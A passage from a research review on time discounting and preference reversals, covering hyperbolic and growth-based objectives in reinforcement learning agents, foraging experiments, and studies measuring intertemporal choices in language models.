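Their use of the term explains why they say Fedus and colleagues' agent cannot model preference reversals over time. Its policy does not depend on elapsed time, so it cannot act differently when it encounters the same situation again later. But a payment four months away and a payment one month away are different situations, so a planner that does not track elapsed time can still switch as a payment approaches, just as the naive planner buys the membership and then goes home.

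In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) applied this approach to the Atari games. They argue that Fedus and colleagues' agent pursues an objective that resets at every step, so its policy need not be optimal for any fixed objective. Their own agent also combines values for several discount factors, but it multiplies the weight of each γ by γ^t after t steps and then rescales the weights. The smaller factors soon have almost no weight, so the agent becomes more patient as the game goes on.

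The consistent agent did better than the resetting agent on 39 of 50 games, with a mean improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. Both agents discounted hyperbolically, so the comparison does not show that hyperbolic discounting beats exponential discounting. Moghimi and colleagues also gave the resetting agent access to the elapsed time, and it still did worse. But part of the advantage may come from the consistent agent's growing patience, which could raise scores by itself.

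### Learning an equilibrium between selves

Other researchers let the agent's preferences reset and train it to be sophisticated. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the game between an agent's successive selves in continuous time. Almost all earlier continuous-time methods assumed consistent preferences. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies whether equilibria exist in games of this kind and how to compute them step by step.

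The problem of multiple equilibria that Lattimore and Hutter described can be severe. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites work by the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who found a continuum of equilibria when they put a form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting into a standard model of saving. Sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumers, who foresee that their preferences will change, still save less than exponential ones.

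## Agents trained to maximise growth or reward rate

The planners described so far reverse their preferences because a designer gave them a discount function that causes reversals. If the economic result also holds in machine learning, an agent trained only to make its wealth grow could reverse its preferences as Fiona does, even though nobody made it impatient.

### What standard training maximises

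Most reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of rewards, an average over many imagined runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) that this is the wrong target for an agent that gets only one run. In their example, a robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points in total. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and keep earning.

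The same problem appears when an agent has to learn how to bet on the coin toss that adds 50% to the stake or removes 40%. In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that have led to higher reward. They then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting each run with a wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025, a loss of about 1.3% a round. The typical agent was ruined, though more slowly than if it had staked everything, which loses about 5% a round.

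The mean was 115 over those 100 runs but about 48,000 over a million runs, because a few runs ended with enormous wealth. Baumann and colleagues think such runs also misled the agent in training. It came across some of them in its 100,000 episodes and so learned to value risky stakes highly.

Average-reward training maximises the reward per step over an endless run. As usually defined, it takes the expected value first and only then lets time go to infinity. Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out that it therefore has the same flaw in the coin toss, where expected wealth rises fastest if the agent stakes everything. It would do better with the delivery robot, because the expected total from the direct route never exceeds 8,910 points, so the average per step falls towards zero, while the safe route earns four points a step forever.

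Fiona's repeated choice does not have this problem, because her payments are certain. An average-reward agent in her place would learn to wait for the $150, as the long-run rule requires. Expected values are misleading when gains are both risky and proportional to what the agent already has, and researchers have proposed three remedies for that case.

### Learned transformations of the return

One remedy keeps the learning algorithm and changes the reward. If the agent's reward in the coin toss is the change in the logarithm of its wealth, then maximising the expected sum also maximises growth. But the designer has to know that gains are multiplicative. The 2023 method of Baumann and colleagues estimates a suitable function from data instead:

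1. Run the agent once and record its return (the reward accumulated so far, which in the coin toss is its wealth) after every step.
2. Plot the logarithm of each squared change against the return just before it, and fit a smooth curve. The curve gives the typical size of a change at each level of return.
3. Construct a function whose slope at each level is 1 divided by that typical size, so that it rises slowly where changes are large.
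4. Train the agent on the changes in this function.

If an agent stakes everything in the coin toss, its wealth changes by 50% or 40%, so the typical change is proportional to wealth. A function whose slope is proportional to 1 / wealth is a logarithm, so the method should find approximately the right function without being given the rules of the game.

| Reward in training | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds | Mean wealth |
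|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned function | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Both transformations turned a losing agent into a winning one. Neither agent seems to have found the Kelly stake, since betting that stake, a quarter of wealth, every round gives a median final wealth of about 49,800. The learned function's higher median is weak evidence that it beats the logarithm, because final wealth varies so much that the median of 100 runs is uncertain.

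Baumann and colleagues also tried the exponential transformation that is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. With the risk-averse version of it, the agent learned to bet nothing. They explain that this transformation suits returns that grow ever more slowly, like a logarithm, whereas wealth in the coin toss grows exponentially.

They then tested the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, lengthening part of the apparatus between training and testing. In the first task, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the transformation helped slightly when the pole was made twice as long. In the second, a jointed arm reaches for a target. When one of the arm's links was made 50% longer, only the agent trained with the transformation could still do the task. The method needs a complete record of returns before it can update the agent, which rules out algorithms that learn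 after every step. The transformation also depends only on the return so far, though in a complex task it might need to depend on the agent's situation too.

### A geometric-mean objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, put the growth rate into the objective itself. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × long-run growth rate,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When gains are multiplicative, the geometric mean of the growth factors, such as √(1.5 × 0.6) for a player who stakes everything in the coin toss, gives the growth rate.

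Rewards in most tasks are not growth factors, and some are negative, so the agent cannot simply take their geometric mean. Sheng and Baumann add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the total's absolute value, and restore the total's sign. The result is only loosely a growth rate, because it does not compare the return at the end of the window with the return at the start.

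With λ = 1, the method learns a winning strategy in the coin toss. Sheng and Baumann also tested it on a simulated lunar landing, with a window of two steps, and on the pole-balancing task, with a window of five. In the landing task, the method did better than the same algorithm without the growth term at every non-zero λ they tried, and in the pole-balancing task it did better at most of them. So far the method works only when the agent has a limited set of actions, and the designer has to tune both λ and N.

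### Training over repeated rounds

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, have the agent make the same choice several times within each training episode, carrying its wealth from one round to the next. They do not change the reward or the objective.

In the simplest task that Verbruggen and colleagues gave their agents, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a risky one halves it with probability p and otherwise doubles it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p exceeds 0.53, and one that maximises growth should switch at 0.37. At p = 0.45, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average, but its long-run growth factor is only about 1.07 per round. The researchers trained 40 agents for each setting. The agents switched near 0.53 when each episode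 had one round, and the switching point moved towards 0.37 when episodes had more rounds.

In a second task, agents chose what fraction of their wealth to put into an investment that triples with probability p and otherwise loses 80%. An expected-value maximiser invests everything once p exceeds about 0.29. An agent following the more cautious Kelly rule invests 37.5% at p = 0.5. Agents trained on a single round behaved like expected-value maximisers, and those trained on up to 20 rounds came close to the Kelly rule.

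This success is surprising because the reward in the second task was still final wealth minus initial wealth, and investing everything maximises its expected value however many rounds there are. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate what an agent experiences in long episodes. Over 20 rounds at p = 0.5, for example, investing everything multiplies wealth by about 12,000 on average, but almost two-thirds of that average comes from runs with at most one loss, which occur once in about 50,000 episodes. Training lasted 100,000 episodes, so even an agent that always invested everything would have seen about two such runs. The agents became cautious because they rarely saw the outcomes that contribute most to their expected reward. With enough training, an agent that learned its expected reward accurately should go back to investing everything.

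All three remedies have worked only in simple environments, and Baumann and colleagues call them starting points. The discount factor is one of the problems they leave open. They cite Adamou and colleagues' work on discounting and growth, and write that how to connect it explicitly to reinforcement learning "is an open research question". In 2023, Baumann and colleagues had suggested that such a connection might make the discount factor unnecessary.

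### Foraging and the marginal value theorem

The coin-toss experiments vary risk, but every round is the same length, so the agent never has to weigh a reward against the time it takes. In foraging tasks it does, because it collects food from a patch that gradually runs out and has to decide when to leave for a fresh one.

The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the departure time that maximises the long-run rate. If staying T steps in a patch yields G(T), and travel to the next patch takes τ steps, the rate is G(T) / (T + τ). It is highest where

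G′(T) = G(T) / (T + τ).

The left side is the patch's current yield per step, and the right side is the long-run rate. The agent should leave when the current yield falls to the long-run rate. This is Fiona's long-run rule applied at each moment. In a patch whose yield falls by about 1% a step, the best stay is about 86 steps if travel takes 50 steps, and about 115 if it takes 100.

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two such patches. Whenever an agent entered one patch, the other became fresh again. The distance between the patches varied from 5 to 12 metres in training, and each agent then foraged at four fixed distances. The agents learned to stay longer when the patches were further apart, by 9.6 steps for each extra metre. But on average they stayed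 15.8 steps longer than was optimal under the theorem (standard error 2.7).

Wispinski and colleagues trained the agents to maximise exponentially discounted reward. This should make them stay too long in a patch, because leaving means giving up food now for more food after the journey, and discounting reduces the value of the later food. They trained three agents at each of four discount factors, and those that discounted less came closer to the long-run optimum (a correlation of −0.66). Compared with the best policy for their own discount factor, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps too long on average. However, they stayed too long at the two shorter distances and left too early at the longest, so these errors partly cancel in the average.

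*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compares three algorithms in a two-dimensional version with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. By the paper's formula, the best stay in a patch ranges from 24 steps at the shortest distance to 40 at the longest. DreamerV2 learns a world model that predicts what the agent will see and earn, and trains on futures simulated with it. The other two, PPO and R2D2, learn from experience without such a model.

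DreamerV2 stayed for close to the theorem's optimal time at all four distances, though usually a little too long. PPO stayed far too long, and its stays were longest at the distance where the optimal stay was shortest. R2D2 did not learn the task. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, more than reward maximisation alone, leads to efficient foraging. Their comparison does not establish this, because they did not tune any of the algorithms, and the algorithms differ in much besides the world model. Wispinski and colleagues' agents also had no world model, yet they were close to optimal on average once their discounting is taken into account.

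In both studies, the agents maximised discounted reward rather than reward rate. Exponential discounting made them deviate from the best long-run rate, but it gives an agent no reason to depart from its own plan. An agent that stays in a patch and later leaves has not reversed its preference either, because the patch has become poorer.

*Why wait?* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a resource grows by a constant amount per period and an agent discounts exponentially at 5% a period. The agent should collect the resource in period 20, so it waits in periods 5 and 15 but would collect immediately in period 25. It switches because the resource's proportional growth has fallen below 5%. The agent planned from the start to collect at that point, so it has not grown more impatient, although it may look that way.

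### Scores that do and do not produce a reversal

None of these works addresses whether an agent trained for growth would reverse its preferences as Fiona does. The analysis below is original, and it indicates that the answer depends on how the training score counts time.

Suppose an agent can take $100 in month 4 or $150 in month 5, and can change its mind until the $100 arrives. It starts with $1,000, which earns no interest. The table compares three scores that could each be called "growth". The first is the sum of the agent's log gains over a six-month episode. The second is its gain divided by the time from the start of the episode to the payment. The third is the same ratio, except that whenever the agent replans, it measures the time to the payment from that moment.

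| Months elapsed | Sum of log gains | Gain per month from the start | Gain per month from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 against 0.140: waits | $25 against $30: waits | $25 against $30: waits |
| 1 | 0.095 against 0.140: waits | $25 against $30: waits | $33.33 against $37.50: waits |
| 2 | 0.095 against 0.140: waits | $25 against $30: waits | $50 against $50: indifferent |
| 3 | 0.095 against 0.140: waits | $25 against $30: waits | $100 against $75: takes $100 |

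**Log gains over a fixed episode.** The log gains from any month onwards add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus the logarithm of current wealth. This agent therefore ranks the payments as a Kelly bettor with a fixed end date does, and never reverses its preference. Designers usually add an exponential discount factor to such a sum. If the factor were below about 0.68 a month, the agent would take the $100 in all four rows, so it still wouldn't reverse.

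The end of the episode can still make the agent's choices look inconsistent. If the choice repeats for 24 months, the agent has time for four payments of $150 and one of $100, but not for five of $150. An agent that waits for the $150 in the first four rounds has to take the $100 in the fifth. It planned this from the start, so there is no dynamic reversal.

**Gain per month from the start** always divides each payment by the same number of months, four for the $100 and five for the $150, so the comparison never changes. Baumann and colleagues used this kind of score in their pole-balancing and arm experiments, dividing the total transformed gain in an episode by the number of steps.

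This score reliably prevents reversals only if the agent can tell how much time has passed. Suppose training episodes begin four, three, two or one month before the $100, equally often, and the agent sees only how many months remain. Across these episodes, taking the $100 averages $52.08 a month and waiting averages $48.13. The agent therefore learns to take the $100 when it is a month away, even in episodes that began four months ahead, where waiting would have scored higher. If it could bind itself at the start of such an episode, it would choose the $150, so this is a dynamic reversal. An agent that knows the elapsed time, or can work it out from memory, can avoid the mistake.

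Fiona re-evaluates by **gain per month from now**, which produces her reversal at a horizon of two months. A planner with a world model would behave this way if at every step it searched for the plan with the highest gain per month from that moment on. DreamerV2 would not behave this way, because it adds up discounted rewards.

Training could also produce the reversal in an agent that does no explicit planning. Many algorithms credit each action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. If a designer replaced that sum with the average reward per month, each action's average would be measured from the time of that action to the payment. One month before the $100 is due, the agent would learn that choosing it scores $100 a month and waiting scores $75 a month.

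The three remedies for the coin toss do not lead to preference reversal, because they all use what Adamou and colleagues call a fixed time frame, and the reversal requires an adaptive one. The learned transformation uses either a sum or an average from the start of the episode. The geometric-mean objective uses the same window length for every action, and repeated-round training uses the same number of rounds.

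When the options take different amounts of time, a different drawback of fixing the number of rounds is that the agent gains nothing by finishing early. If every episode consisted of ten choices between the $100 and the $150, the agent would always choose the $150. That is the right choice when the $100 takes four months, but when it takes one month, the agent would earn $75 a month instead of $100. To teach an agent the value of time, the designer has to fix the number of months in an episode and let the number of rounds vary.

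An average-reward agent subtracts its long-run reward rate for each month of waiting, so its preference does not reverse once it has learned that rate. While it is still learning, its estimate of the rate may rise above $50 a month in the middle of a round, and it would then switch from the $150 to the $100. An observer would see the switch, but it would happen because the estimate changed, not because the payments were closer.

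### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested a growth-trained agent for preference reversal. The coin-toss studies measure how much an agent stakes, and the foraging studies measure when it leaves a patch. Neither kind of study offers the agent the same choice between two dated payments at successive times. The closest simulation is by Schultheis and colleagues. Their agent first goes for a smaller, sooner reward and later for a larger one, but it switches because of a discount function that they built in.

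A direct test would be easy to run, because the task is as simple as the coin toss. An experimenter could train separate agents on each of the three scores in the table, then compare what each agent chooses in rounds where its first choice is binding with what it does in rounds where it can switch. If the analysis is right, only the agents scored from the present moment should commit to the $150 but take the $100 when free to switch. The agents scored from the start should do the same if the experimenter hides the elapsed time from them and varies when their episodes begin.

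## Time preferences measured in language models

Developers train a language model first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. They don't give it a discount function or train it to make its wealth grow. Any time preferences it has come from these two stages of training, and researchers have to infer them from its choices, as they do with people and animals. So far they have mostly asked one-off hypothetical questions about money.

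### A hyperbola for GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. They then converted these amounts into discount factors and checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic function fit them better.

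For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. In larger models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse. Mazeika and colleagues consider this highly significant because a hyperbola gives more weight to the distant future. They conclude that larger models care considerably about future value.

That conclusion does not follow from the shape of the curve, which shows how the discount rate changes with delay but not how high the rate is. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month values $1,000 in five years at about $16 today, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 per month values it at about $547.

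The fit does not establish a static reversal either, because the earlier payment was always immediate. Suppose a model discounts the later payment by 1 / (1 + kD), where D is the delay between the two payments, regardless of when they occur. Its choices between immediate and later payments would fit a hyperbola exactly, but delaying both payments equally would never change its preference. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to ask about two future payments.

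Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models from the main analysis if their answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, so the trend with scale describes only models that behaved as if they had a discount function.

### Choices that fit no discount function

Many models do not behave that way. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on choices between earlier and later payments, with amounts of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. It estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one.

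Under any discounting rule, a longer delay calls for a larger premium, but most of the models did not follow this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, the premium shrank as the delay grew in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size, was the clearest exception. Its premiums rose with the delay with thinking on or off, although they differed between the two modes.

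These results conflict less with the hyperbolic fits than they seem to. Those fits were best for the largest models, whereas Tak and colleagues tested mostly small ones. Tak and colleagues also reported the kind of erratic answers that Mazeika and colleagues excluded.

Some of the questions Tak and colleagues asked could have tested for static reversal. For example, they offered $20 today or $25 in two weeks, then the same amounts in two and four weeks, and in four and six weeks. The delay between the two payments is always two weeks, while the horizon grows from zero to four weeks. But the equation they fitted includes only the delay and the premium, so it pools the three horizons. The published results do not show whether any model switched its choice as the horizon grew.

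### Different measures of patience

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. The questionnaire assumes that discounting is hyperbolic and estimates its steepness, k. The last column of the table converts each k into a value for $100.

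| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93.02 |
| People in a comparison group | 0.013 | $71.94 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | $57.14 |

By this measure, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than ordinary people. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried a second method, Qwen3-4B looked less patient than people, not far more patient as before. The researchers kept the earlier sum and the delay from each question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the earlier one, until the model changed its answer. It did so in 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076.

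Part of the difference may come from the search, which narrows the range of amounts after every answer, so one erratic answer can send it to the wrong range. A model with a stable preference would still have given similar results under both methods.

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The two answers are enough to calculate β and δ, the two parameters of the quasi-hyperbolic function. They asked each model 100 times and compared the results with survey data from 53 countries. The models generally had a higher β (less present bias) and a higher δ (more patience) than almost every country.

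They also report a δ above 1 for four models and a β of 1.13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, values that make no economic sense and that they take as signs of poor reasoning. However, the δ values are hard to reconcile with the answers in their table. Each model's median answer was between $100 and $110 for one year, and between $150 and $310 for ten. In their formula, δ is the ninth root of the ratio of the one-year answer to the ten-year answer, so any such pair gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97.

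The models' median answers were $105 for one year and $259 for ten, which give a β of 1.05. This β above 1 may come from compound-interest calculations. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $105 in one year, and at 10% it grows to $259 in ten. A model that used the compound-interest formula for both questions, but with different rates, would appear to favour the future without having any time preference.

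*EconEvals* (2025) tests a model's time preference separately from its ability to calculate with interest rates. In the first version, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. If its choices are consistent enough, they imply an annual interest rate. In the second version, the prompt states an interest rate between 1% and 20% and the model has to choose by it, which shows whether it can do the calculation. The first version may not measure the model's own patience, since a model might choose differently for a user than for itself.

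### Option order and deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked each of 30 models 960 questions about choosing between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Most of the questions set a deadline. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the correct choice whatever the model's time preference.

Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year payment in 47% to 53% of these questions because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the options, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases. An older version, Qwen3-4B, was less sensitive to order at the longer deadlines but did worse overall, with 24% correct, because it usually preferred the larger sum even though it would come too late.

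The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini were right 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did not reason about the deadline and only followed a crude rule of taking the early payment if the deadline is under ten years away and the late one otherwise. But the late payment arrives after exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would lead to the same choices. Varying the arrival dates would show whether the models apply the rule blindly.

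The order of the options also affected some of the stronger models when there was no deadline and so no correct answer. The table shows how often each one chose the ten-year payment.

| Model | Ten-year payment listed second | Ten-year payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Sonnet mostly chose whichever option came second, so its overall figure of 55% does not show a mild preference for waiting. Opus and GPT-5.4 did prefer to wait.

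Researchers often deal with order effects by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This removes position bias from the average, but a model that always picks the second option will wrongly appear indifferent between the two payments at every amount.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted their main model's preferences by adding to its internal activations a vector that represents long-term thinking. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

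### Instructions, personas and reasoning

If a model's time preferences depend on the prompt, a user might be able to set them. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave each model a numbered list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first choice in which it would take the later payment. From this number they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

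A model that fully followed instructions would move from one end of this range to the other when told to be future-oriented instead of present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the model to a random number generator.

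The two models that followed instructions also became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster, and more patient when it cast them as a finance minister. Telling them they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made little difference.

The format may have made the other models look worse than they are. They had to work through eight choices and reply with a single number, so a wrong answer might reflect difficulty with the task rather than with the idea of patience. The format also hides inconsistency, because a single number can't show whether a model would switch back further down the list.

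DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini both reason before answering. Tak and colleagues found that thinking mode generally made models' choices more consistent, but the effect of reasoning on patience varies. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, saying it could use the money immediately. The number of questions in which a larger later sum could change its answer fell from 26 to 10. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 8 to 12.

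Reasoning also changed how the models played a role. On the standard questionnaire, telling the two Qwen models that they were addicted to heroin raised their k by a factor of about 1.6, not far from the factor of two between the human groups. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in this role, it played a patient in recovery who was practising self-control, and it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had today.

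The written reasoning also does not reliably explain the choice. In the same role, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the later sum was $924, its written reasoning favoured the money today, and the model chose that. At $925 the reasoning was almost the same, but the model chose to wait.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

All of these studies record preferences at a single moment. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) came closer to a dynamic test by asking the same agent repeatedly. The researchers adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1, which ended the run, or wait. If it waited until the end, it received 2. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models, and most of the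 prompts gave the agent an age, a liking for sweets or both.

About 6.2% of the agents claimed the reward at the first step, and 17.6% had claimed it by the end, so about 11.4% waited at first but claimed it later.

This differs slightly from Fiona's reversal. Her $100 has a fixed date that gets closer, whereas the single marshmallow is available immediately at every step, so the horizon stays at zero and only the delay until the larger reward shrinks. Under exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, waiting therefore becomes more attractive at every step, and an agent that waits once should wait until the end. Following her rule, Fiona would take the single marshmallow at the first step, because an immediate payment has an infinite growth rate.

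The agents that claimed the reward after the first step did depart from what their earlier choices implied, but none of these discount functions explains why. Chance could account for many of these cases, because the researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to the models' answers. If each waiting agent had a 0.7% chance of claiming the reward at every step after the first, about as many would have claimed it as actually did. Chance is not the whole explanation, because for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral, the likelihood of claiming the reward rose again late in the run.

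Personas had the largest effects. At any given step, the odds of claiming the reward were almost nine times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and about four times as high for an agent that craved sweets as for one with no stated attitude to sweets. Agents that claimed the reward early most often cited temptation, while those that claimed it late more often weighed costs and benefits or wrote that they were tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are more likely to have learned how people write about self-control than to have been running out of some internal resource.

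*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion experiment, ran a similar test 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. 12.5% of the agents claimed the reward at the first step, and 24.1% had claimed it by the end. Nearly all the agents waited when the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, so most of the impatience came from the roles. Requiring the agents to question themselves before each decision raised the odds of giving in by about 40%.

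Both experiments differ greatly from the work that deployed agents do. The agents had nothing to do but wait, and had made no plan of their own that they could abandon. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that their test does not cover replanning or open-ended tool use, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents that work over many turns to future research.

### Growth maximisation or imitation?

Fiona's rule cannot have produced GPT-4o's hyperbola, although the curve looks like her discount function. She would always have taken the immediate $1,000, whereas GPT-4o waited if the later payment was large enough. She would be less extreme if there were time between repeated choices, but the questions didn't mention repetition, the model's wealth or what it could do with the payment.

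The choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years is a better test, because neither payment is immediate. The $20,000 works out to $40,000 a year, and $300,000 in ten years works out to $30,000 a year, so Fiona would take the $20,000. However much she had saved, she would need at least $400,000 to wait. Rios-Sialer and colleagues break down the choices by amount for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Qwen3-4B. When there was no deadline, all four models chose the $300,000 every time.

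So, unlike Fiona, these models were not maximising growth with an adaptive time frame. Their choice fits an investor with a fixed time frame whose savings earn less than about 33% a year, but it fits any other reasonably patient agent just as well.

Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the hyperbolic discounting. People's choices often look hyperbolic, and language models learn from what people write. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data may explain why larger models have similar values, although they do not test this for discounting. Models also become less patient when given the persona of a child or someone with a craving, which suggests imitation.

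However, the models were five to eight times more patient than people on a standard questionnaire, so they do not copy people's choices exactly. They may instead copy what people write about such choices. Textbooks explain compound interest, and financial advice and recovery stories tend to praise waiting. This would explain the answers that match interest rates of 5% and 10%, and the imaginary heroin patient who waited 117 days for no benefit.

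The weakness of this explanation is that almost any result matches some text. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), GPT-4 played a child who could have one candy now or two after two hours. It was more inclined to wait when the delay was 15 minutes, as in the original marshmallow experiment. It might have been repeating what it had read about the experiment, but a 15-minute wait is also easier than a two-hour one.

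Researchers could distinguish growth maximisation from imitation by keeping the payments the same and changing only the time frame. In one version, the model's next opportunity would come on a fixed date. In the other, it would come as soon as the model was paid. A growth maximiser without savings would discount only in the second version. A model repeating familiar answers would have no reason to treat them differently, unless it recognised the problem and worked out the growth rates.

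Dynamic reversal is in one respect easier to test for in language models than in people. If a model has no memory of earlier sessions and a question mentions only delays, such as "in four weeks", the model receives the same input whenever the question is asked. So apart from random variation, its preferences are time invariant, a property Halevy had to test for in students. A static reversal in such a model would therefore imply a dynamic one.

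Researchers could not safely draw the same inference about an agent in the middle of a long task. The agent may have access to the date, the time it has already waited and its original plan, and any of these could change its answer. Researchers would have to run the test twice, once in fresh sessions and once with an agent that has access to its earlier choices.

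## What an observed reversal can and cannot prove

An agent that plans to wait for the $150 and later takes the $100 has changed its choice, but an observer cannot tell why from those two choices alone. Fiona's rule produces this pattern, but so can a discount function copied from people, news that arrives in the meantime, or randomness. Some of these causes involve no mistake.

### An uncertain risk of losing the payment

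A promised payment may never arrive. If the risk of losing it is a constant λ per month, the chance that it is still on offer after t months is e^(−λt), so an agent that maximises its expected payment discounts exponentially at the rate λ. Sozou's 1998 result, which Fedus and colleagues used to justify their hyperbolic agent, concerns an agent that does not know λ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that such an agent should average the exponential functions, weighting each by the probability of its λ.

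Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow the exponential density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which makes small risks likelier than large ones and has a mean of k. The average discount factor is then

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt),

which is the psychologists' hyperbola.

Now suppose that H months pass and both payments are still on offer. High values of λ have become less plausible, because a high risk would probably have destroyed the offer by now. Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply its density by e^(−λH) and rescale it. The result is another exponential density, with a mean of k / (1 + kH). Schultheis and colleagues give the same update for the wider family of gamma densities. With the new mean in place of k, the discount factor for a further delay D is

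1 / (1 + kD / (1 + kH)) = (1 + kH) / (1 + kH + kD).

This is exactly the factor the agent put between the two payments at the start, so its ranking does not change.

With k = 1, for example, the agent takes $100 today over $150 in a month, but plans to wait for the $150 if the payments are four and five months away, because the discount factor between those dates is 5/6. If the offer is still open after four months, the agent's estimate of the risk falls from 1 to 0.2 per month. The discount factor for the last month is then 1 / 1.2, which is still 5/6. The agent therefore waits as planned, so its reversal is static but not dynamic.

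In Halevy's terms, this agent lacks time invariance, because it trusts a four-month-old offer more than a new one. If an experimenter made a new offer in month 4 instead of returning to the old one, the agent would take the $100, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had abandoned its plan.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plan if and only if it discounts exponentially for time itself, whatever the pattern of the risk. Such an agent is more patient about distant payments exactly when the risk falls over time. People's risk of death rises with age after childhood, which should have the opposite effect. But people do not know how frail they are, and each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. If this learning outweighs ageing, they will also appear to discount hyperbolically.

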